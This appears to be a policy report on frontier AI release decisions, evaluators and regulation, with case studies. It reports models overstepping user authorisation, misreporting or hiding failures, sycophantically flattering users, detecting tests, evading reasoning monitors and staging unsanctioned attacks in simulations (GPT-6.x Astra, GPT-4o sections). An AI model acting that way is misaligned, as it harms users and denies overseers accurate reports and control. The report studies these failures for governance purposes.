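Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the access falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees on the facts, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*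 (2026), that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

The restrictions on conversations matter most for borderline decisions. A researcher may think a model is much closer to a threshold than its test scores suggest, and an evaluator would probably learn this by talking to the researcher. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns in such a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is much better than silence, though readers still would not learn what the researcher thought.

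OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, and can say publicly if they meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less so for a finding that the evidence for a release was too weak, because attackers gain nothing from learning that.

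If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes first to a contact at OpenAI and then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go directly to the committee, which will receive Transluce's full report without redactions. Because the committee can halt a release, this is the clearest known way for an outside finding to stop an OpenAI model, but the committee would decide whether to act on it.

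Evaluators have different arrangements for conflicts of interest. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessments include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. OpenAI also approves individual Transluce staff and can screen them for conflicts, security and confidentiality. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. Such work is weaker evidence of independent oversight than an investigation written for the public, even if Goodfire does it very well.

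*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists criteria for independence, including that an evaluator hold no equity in the company it evaluates. But Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding better. An evaluator that depends on repeat business has a reason to avoid upsetting the client, even if no payment depends on the result.

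Published findings can have an effect even when the evaluator has no formal power. NPR reports that METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research caused concern in the field and led some people to call for new regulation.

### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable in Europe

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this category. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can sign the code of practice to help show that they comply, or use other means.

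Under the code, a company must examine at least four risks for each model: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It compares its evidence with the risk tiers it has defined, allows for a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must account for weak elicitation, improvements in ability after the test, and the chance that attackers will get around the safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must reduce it and assess it again, or hold back, restrict or withdraw the model.

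METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary company, offers sample wording for these steps. One of its cyber tiers starts when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Suppose model K can do this with six-hour challenges, which puts it below the tier. If the company chooses a three-hour margin, the tier's safeguards apply from five hours upwards, so K would need them, including identity checks on users who want advanced hacking help. With a one-hour margin, K would not need them. The code requires an appropriate margin but lets the company choose its size.

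For biology, METR's draft treats a new model as having reached the relevant tier if its proxy test scores are similar to those of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise. The draft notes that the developers of all three took precautions because their models might have reached that tier. Under this rule, model K's developer would not need to argue at length about what its quiz score means.

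METR's draft also gives outsiders a veto in one situation. A governance board and a third-party organisation should both approve the safety case before a company internally uses a model that could greatly speed up AI research. The code does not require this, and METR presents the tiers and safeguards as examples that companies may replace.

A company following the code therefore has to judge that a model's risk is acceptable before releasing it, and an unclear test result is not enough on its own. The company makes this judgement itself and reports it to the EU's AI Office, but it does not need the office's approval before launching.

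### The Commission's powers and the research exemption

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can therefore block a model in the European market, but the company could still release it elsewhere.

The Commission can act much more easily against a model with a known problem than against model K. It can require extra safeguards only if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, and a failure to rule out danger might not meet that standard. The Commission may have a simpler case if the company tested K badly, because the Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. Either way, an investigation takes time, and the Act doesn't require the company to wait for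 one before launching.

Lawyers disagree about how much the Act applies before a model is launched. It exempts research, testing and development on AI models before companies place them on the market, as well as models made solely for scientific research. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over what happens in a company's test environments, even if a model escapes and damages someone else's systems.

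The opposing argument relies on another part of the Act, which requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may come from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. That word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test that reaches other people's computers is arguably no longer confined to a laboratory. This reading seems better for a model that is on the market or on its way there, but it is less convincing for a research model the company never intends to release.

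### Disclosure laws in California and New York

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, California's Senate Bill 53 requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The law does not let the state block a release.

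The company must also follow its own safety framework, so a promise to stop in certain circumstances becomes legally enforceable. If model K's developer had promised to stop unless tests showed that a model was safe, releasing K would break the law. The developer could release K and publish the mixed results if it had promised only to weigh the evidence carefully. The law gives companies some reason to write vaguer frameworks. They can also revise a framework, as long as they publish the changes and their reasons within 30 days.

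The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, and the final version dropped the prohibition. The final version is much closer to California's law. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

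Under the lost prohibition, a court could have asked whether releasing K after inconclusive tests was unreasonable given what the company knew, even if the company had followed its own framework exactly. But companies would have had little idea in advance what counted as unreasonable.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, and bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should oversee all this and make sure the company fixes any problems.

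The accord creates no legal requirements and gives the government no power to stop a launch, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, welcomed it as companies accepting responsibility. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The announcement does not establish that the board can refuse a release, though it could still have real influence.

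| Rule | Can an authority block a launch? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing a model; no prior approval needed | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | No, disclosure and compliance with the company's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, mainly disclosure and incident reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
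| White House accord | No, voluntary controls | None |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European penalty is €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which the state starts to count a developer as large. A company might treat that as a minor cost if a delay would be expensive, though the bad publicity could hurt it more than the penalty.

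### Should companies need a licence?

Under a licensing system, a company would need the government's permission before releasing a powerful model, much as US drug makers do before selling a new drug. OpenAI once supported the idea. Its CEO, Sam Altman, recommended a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, and a month later OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) included a section on registration and licensing for highly capable models. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

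Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing system in 2023, and in September 2025 they introduced a bill that would require developers to join a federal testing programme before deploying advanced AI. Supporters argue that a common rule would ease the worry about rivals that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. If every American developer had to wait for the same approval, none would fall behind the others by being careful, though they might still fall behind foreign companies.

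According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor opposed licensing in 2023. They expected the cost of building capable models to keep falling, which would make licensing hard to enforce, and they worried that licensing would concentrate power in the few companies able to get a licence.

Companies can also release models faster than a regulator can review them. Anthropic released three models, from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, between June and November 2026. A regulator that took six months to review the first would still have been working on it when the third came out. The regulator could license a company's procedures instead of each model, but it would then be less likely to catch an individual dangerous release.

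*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that goes beyond disclosure to include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and broader measures to control the pace of development. Amodei writes that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He also wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees on both points, though Mowshowitz thinks liability alone is not enough because the incentives do not line up.

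Nothing looks clearly wrong with model K, so a licensing law would have to specify who bears the burden of proof. K's developer might never be able to prove that K was safe. If the regulator instead had to prove that K was dangerous, K would get its licence, and the public might trust it more than the evidence justified. A regulator could at least apply the same standard to every company, whereas no company can impose a standard on its rivals.

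It would also need to know as much about K as the company does. Embedded evaluators could help, but their current agreements with OpenAI were not written for this purpose. For example, Transluce's unredacted report goes to a committee of OpenAI's own foundation, and the terms Transluce has published do not provide for sending it to a government.

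## Choosing between full release, limited release, delay and cancellation

Besides releasing model K to everyone or cancelling it, the developer could test it further, strengthen the safeguards, give it only to selected users, switch off some features, keep it for staff or postpone the launch. The best choice depends on why the safety tests were inconclusive, because an option that works well for one kind of doubt can be useless for another.

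### The options between yes and no

Further testing is worth the wait if the company can name a result that would change its decision and can find out soon whether the test produces it. For K, a trial with 200 volunteers might meet both conditions.

Stronger safeguards suit a company that is unsure how capable its model is but fairly sure that any harm would come from its users. Filters and account bans reduce that harm whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous, which is why Anthropic could release Claude Opus 4 without settling whether it was. These safeguards can also disrupt customers' work. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its safety checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the model's action before it continues, while a task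 running through OpenAI's interface for developers stops. OpenAI expected more of these delays and interruptions at launch than it wanted in the long run.

Switching off features works when the doubt concerns one subject. K's biology results are unclear, but its help with tasks such as tax returns raises no concern, so the company could turn off only the biology answers. Most customers would hardly notice, but biologists would. In *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei saying that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company. Feature limits do little about a general tendency such as dishonesty, because a model can misreport its work in any subject.

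Limiting release to selected users keeps out most of the likely attackers. It can also expose rare faults that a laboratory test would miss. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 500 tasks has about a 5% chance of catching this. If 500 selected users each give the model 20 tasks a day, the chance that the fault appears at least once within three days is about 95%, though somebody still has to notice it. But companies select users they trust, so a month without incidents does not show that the safeguards would hold against people trying to break them.

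Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their most cyber-capable versions for vetted users. Other businesses can therefore buy only less capable versions, which puts hospitals and small software firms without access at a disadvantage when they have to defend themselves against cyberattacks.

Limiting a model to staff keeps it away from outside attackers but puts it close to the company's source code and infrastructure. This option therefore works much better when the concern is misuse than when it is whether the model will stay within its instructions. Staff can also use the model to build its successor, so keeping it internal does not necessarily slow development. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model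 that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The longer wait looks more realistic, because OpenAI needed 26 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding on Astra's cyber abilities.

A delay is only as useful as the work the company does in the meantime, and it is easier to trust if the company says what would end it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A company that postpones a launch could likewise set criteria for ending the delay.

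Cancellation makes most sense when the fault comes from the training itself and no filter can reliably catch it. The company doesn't have to discard all of that training. It can keep the base model, which is the result of the first and largest stage, and redo the later stages.

Companies can combine these options. For K, a sensible combination would be to release the model generally without the biology answers, give a few vetted laboratories full access, and run a larger trial with volunteers to decide whether to restore the biology answers. This would work because the doubt about K is confined to biology. If the company suspected that K lied about its work, a compromise would be harder to find.

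### Why downloadable weights are different

Most of these options depend on the company keeping control of the model. When people use the model through the company's servers, every request goes through the company's filters, and the company can tighten them, ban an account or withdraw the model. If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers, and nobody can recall the copies. The company's filters and monitoring no longer apply to those copies, and people can train them further so that the model stops refusing dangerous requests.

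The difference is large even in a rough calculation. In the earlier example, a dangerous model did 50 units of harm without safeguards and 10 with them. Suppose releasing K is worth 2 units and the chance that it is dangerous is p.

- If K stays on the company's servers with safeguards, and the company never withdraws it, release breaks even when 10p = 2, or at a 20% chance of danger.
- If the company would notice the danger a tenth of the way through K's life and withdraw it, a dangerous K would bring only 0.2 units of benefit and 1 unit of harm. The expected value is 2(1 − p) + 0.2p − p, which is 2 − 2.8p, so release breaks even at about 71%.
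- If the company publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw K and attackers can strip out the safeguards. The harm returns to 50 units, and release breaks even at 4%.

The 71% figure fits fraud and other harms that build up gradually, but it is much too generous for biological weapons, because a single attack could do all the harm before anyone noticed a problem. The 4% figure can't be defended in the same way, because it is already based on worst-case assumptions.

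Publishing weights makes it more serious if a company is unsure whether its tests elicited the model's full capabilities, because better tools and prompting can make a model more capable months after its release. The company can reclassify a model on its own servers and add protections. If it has published the weights, it can announce that its assessment was wrong, but it can't add protections to copies that others have downloaded.

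There are good reasons to publish a model's weights despite the risk. Researchers can study the model directly, users can keep their data to themselves, and nobody loses access because the company changes its mind. Releasing the weights only to selected users is hard to sustain, because one leak makes them public. The company can best reduce the risk before publication, by testing what an attacker could do with the model after retraining it.

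### GPT-2, voice mode and gpt-oss

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early model that could write fairly convincing prose. In February it published only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It had not measured how likely this was. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer science graduates had built and released a model of the same size.

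The nine months of GPT-2's staged release gave researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text. It is hard to say whether the model needed so much caution, because an absence of misuse could mean either that it was harmless or that the precaution worked. OpenAI could not take back any version once it had published the weights, but releasing the model in stages let it learn from weaker versions before publishing stronger ones.

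In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a new voice mode for ChatGPT, which it planned to give to a small group of paying users in late June. It then postponed the release by a month, saying that it wanted to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content and that it had to prepare its systems for millions of users. The first group received the feature on 30 July, and most paying users had to wait until late September. Only the first reason concerned safety, and OpenAI did not say how much of the delay was due to each.

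OpenAI delayed its open-weight model twice in 2025. In June, Altman postponed it until later in the summer because researchers had found something unexpected and promising, not because of safety concerns. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, after concluding that even a copy it had retrained to be more capable in biology and cybersecurity did not reach its High level in either area.

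The July delay was a good response to OpenAI's uncertainty. The company did not know what an attacker could make the model do, but it could find out by testing, and it would not get another chance after publication. The delay added about three weeks.

### Mythos and the cyber defenders

According to Constantin, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back their general release until June while it strengthened its cyber safeguards. In the meantime, it limited access to a few partners who worked on cyber defence.

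This option suited Anthropic's main uncertainty, which was apparently whether its safeguards could stop customers from using the models to break into other people's systems. Defenders could use the same abilities to find and fix flaws, and they had much less reason to misuse the models than typical new customers would.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." The claim is plausible, but he was defending the company against a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, and listed Mythos among nine decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially. Four months also overstates the delay, because Anthropic would have needed some of that time to test and prepare any new model.

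The benefit was temporary, as it usually is with cyber abilities. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The partners had at most four months' head start over ordinary customers and about eight months before a foreign rival came close. How much this helped depends on how many flaws they found and fixed in time.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

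OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had cancelled the launch over safety concerns. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help.

OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. These faults are much worse in combination. If a model deletes files without permission and admits it, the user can try to restore them, but if it hides the deletion, the user may not find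 out until the files are needed.

OpenAI's capability thresholds did not help with this decision because they set no limit on how often a model may mislead its user. Comparing the new model with the old one is a reasonable substitute, but the result depends on how good the old one was. The old model, GPT-6 Astra, was fairly good on OpenAI's own tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A new model could be somewhat worse than GPT-6 Astra and still be better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

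*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites a less favourable report on GPT-6 Astra, which Britain's AI Security Institute published on the day of the cancellation. In the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, and sometimes created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. If the institute's tests are the better guide, OpenAI cancelled Astra 6.1 for being worse than GPT-6 Astra, which was already troubling and still on sale.

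Outsiders had little information for judging OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but had to infer what OpenAI meant by staying in scope. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a manufacturer to sell, but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

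The timing was bad for OpenAI because its annual developer event, DevDay, was the next day. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected people to dismiss the announcement as a bid for attention, but thought many people in the field sincerely believe in the dangers and pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. On this evidence, safety looks like the main motive. Jackson still objects to a private company making such decisions alone.

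"Cancellation" is slightly misleading here. OpenAI said it would keep the base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults, and Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the decision as a delay. OpenAI also kept using the 6.1 label. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, covers a different model called GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. The original plan was for an October release, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a better Astra.

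### How GPT-6.2 Astra did on the same points

GPT-6.2 Astra did not clearly fix both faults. According to the system card highlights in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those in which the model works on its own. This suggests OpenAI had largely undone the regression on staying within bounds. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work, which is very close to the honesty problem that had helped sink GPT-6.1.

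OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", which appears to cover the model hiding its coding failures. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report by The New Stack that the model was twice as likely to do this in OpenAI's own tests, but warns that the headline does not give the basis for comparison. Twice a low rate could still be low, so the figure is hard to interpret without the underlying numbers.

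If OpenAI's rule in September was that a new Astra must report its work at least as honestly as the one it replaced, OpenAI broke that rule by releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. It may have had a good reason. The new regression could have been smaller than the cancelled model's, or the other alignment results could have outweighed it. But OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not with the cancelled model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the original problem remained.

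The tests had also become less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz therefore thinks that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. In September, Barez had warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault does not necessarily remove the cause, and that OpenAI would need evidence from beyond those tests. This evidence is more important when a model recognises tests more often.

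OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the choice "for your hardest projects". The omissions matter more in those projects because users are least able to check every step and depend most on the model's own report.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI also paused training twice in the weeks around these launches, which is different from deciding to withhold a model. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, it paused some training for two weeks and its largest run until the 28th. According to OpenAI's November document *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

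A training pause protects against what a model might do while the company is building or testing it. It may delay later launches, but it does not affect a model that is already finished. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting the large run. During the second pause, it released models while its most advanced training was stopped. Gangwar, writing on 29 September, reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before.

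OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra during the same pause, but the two decisions were independent. It paused training because a research model had got onto the internet, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results.

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's recent insistence that its safety measures were solid enough to continue. By 1 September, Axios was reporting that Anthropic had also paused some training, after its models took unauthorised actions in tests run without their normal cyber safeguards. This quick reversal is a reason to treat a company's confidence in its own safeguards with some caution, even when that confidence is sincere.

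### Anthropic's three decisions of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei published an essay that described three separate decisions by Anthropic. Many news reports ran them together.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause is meant to last until the classifiers improve, and Amodei set no date for ending it.

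Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. It limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. When Amodei described this decision, he did not name the model or say how long the limit lasted.

Anthropic delayed the training of its next model. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explains that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to give Anthropic time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei writes that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is not good enough.

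The six weeks and the January deadline therefore apply only to the training delay. Johnson quotes the passage on releases correctly but opens by describing the release pause as six weeks long. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, has a headline about a release, but the text mostly describes training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, leads with the pause in general releases. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, covers the training delay. Lotz mentions both and distinguishes between them.

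Anthropic's release pause could end before January or much later, depending on when the classifiers are ready, so it won't necessarily last six weeks. A model whose pretraining starts in January will not be ready for release until some time after that.

The decisions also respond to different kinds of doubt. Anthropic withheld models from the public because it had found its safeguards against misuse too weak, and more testing of the models would not have strengthened them. It restricted staff use of one model while it was still testing it and improving the controls around it. The training delay concerned a model that did not yet exist, so there were no test results to interpret.

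The training delay is the easiest of the three to doubt. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that, after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The risk of exposure offers some protection, but only if staff can tell a real delay from a gap already in the schedule.

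Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. This is a more substantial sign of commitment, because a company would be unlikely to do that for appearances alone. The pause in general releases also costs Anthropic revenue from the models it holds back.

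Anthropic benefited from announcing the delay. It had listed its shares on 19 November, and ABC News reports that they rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out. It was also under pressure from AI safety advocates. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had recently declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. The delay was therefore not purely a sacrifice, though this doesn't show that Amodei acted for the sake of the share price, which nobody could have predicted with confidence.

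### The record of altered launches

The table covers decisions about who may use a model and leaves out pauses in training.

| Model | Decision | Evidence or concern | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Smaller versions first, February 2019 | Fear of fake news and spam, without measurements | About nine months | Full release in November 2019; OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse |
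| ChatGPT voice mode (OpenAI) | Delay, June 2024, then a small group of users | Refusals needed work; systems not ready for millions of users | One month to the first users, about three to most paying users | Wider release in September 2024 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Delay for safety tests, July 2025 | Unclear what attackers could do with downloadable weights | About three weeks | Weights published on 5 August 2025 |
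| Mythos-class models (Anthropic) | Cyber-defence partners only, from early 2026 | Cyber safeguards not yet strong enough | Up to four months | General release in June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Partial delay, August 2026, then limits on advanced cyber work | Possible, then confirmed, Critical cyber ability | Several weeks | Release began on 3 September 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Cancellation, 28 September 2026 | Worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying in scope and reporting its actions | Permanent for this version | GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, with a regression in reporting obstacles |
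| New frontier models (Anthropic) | Pause in general releases, disclosed 30 November 2026 | Misuse classifiers below the company's standard | Until the classifiers improve | Unresolved in early December 2026 |
| One frontier model (Anthropic) | Limited staff use, disclosed 30 November 2026 | Testing and stronger controls still under way | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Apart from GPT-2's, the delays of known length lasted from a few weeks to about four months. That is long enough to finish a test or improve a filter, but usually too short for the laboratory studies that could settle the hardest safety questions in biology.

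The table cannot show how often companies delay launches for safety, because they choose which delays to disclose. For example, Zico Kolter described in court two formal requests that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee used to delay launches, but the public does not know which launches they were. A company can also postpone a launch without anyone noticing if it has not announced a date. Every case in the table comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, but they may just disclose more of their delays than their rivals do, rather than delay more often.

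The table also doesn't show whether companies acted for safety or for other reasons. Voice mode needed more computing capacity, gpt-oss had already been delayed for research reasons, and a reputation for caution can help a company sell shares. If a delayed model later causes no visible harm, the extra work may have made it safe, or it may never have been dangerous. Outsiders would need test results from before and after the delay to tell which, and OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra left out the version the company had cancelled.

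## Releases that went ahead despite doubts

Three months before OpenAI delayed its open-weight model for more safety tests, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It did so even though some of its own testers thought something was wrong with the update, and it withdrew the update within days. Outsiders know more about the decision to release it than about most others because OpenAI published an account and journalists later interviewed many of the people involved.

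### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI wanted the April update to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests such changes separately, then combines them in one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

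Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive plans.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which compare how small groups of users react to different versions. The winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

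OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, an exercise it calls a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and its praise was excessive.

Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. But if the employees are right, OpenAI's account makes the warning sound vaguer than it was.

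OpenAI's other tests could not settle the matter. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The A/B results were little help because people tend to like flattery. Users would probably have preferred HH whether it was a better assistant or just a more flattering one. A larger trial would have measured their preference more precisely but would not have shown the reason for it.

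OpenAI launched HH because the users had reacted well to it, and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. Complaints began immediately. When one user asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions it gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call".

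The March version that OpenAI had just restored had a similar fault. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March update was one of them. Going back further would have removed improvements in maths, science and coding.

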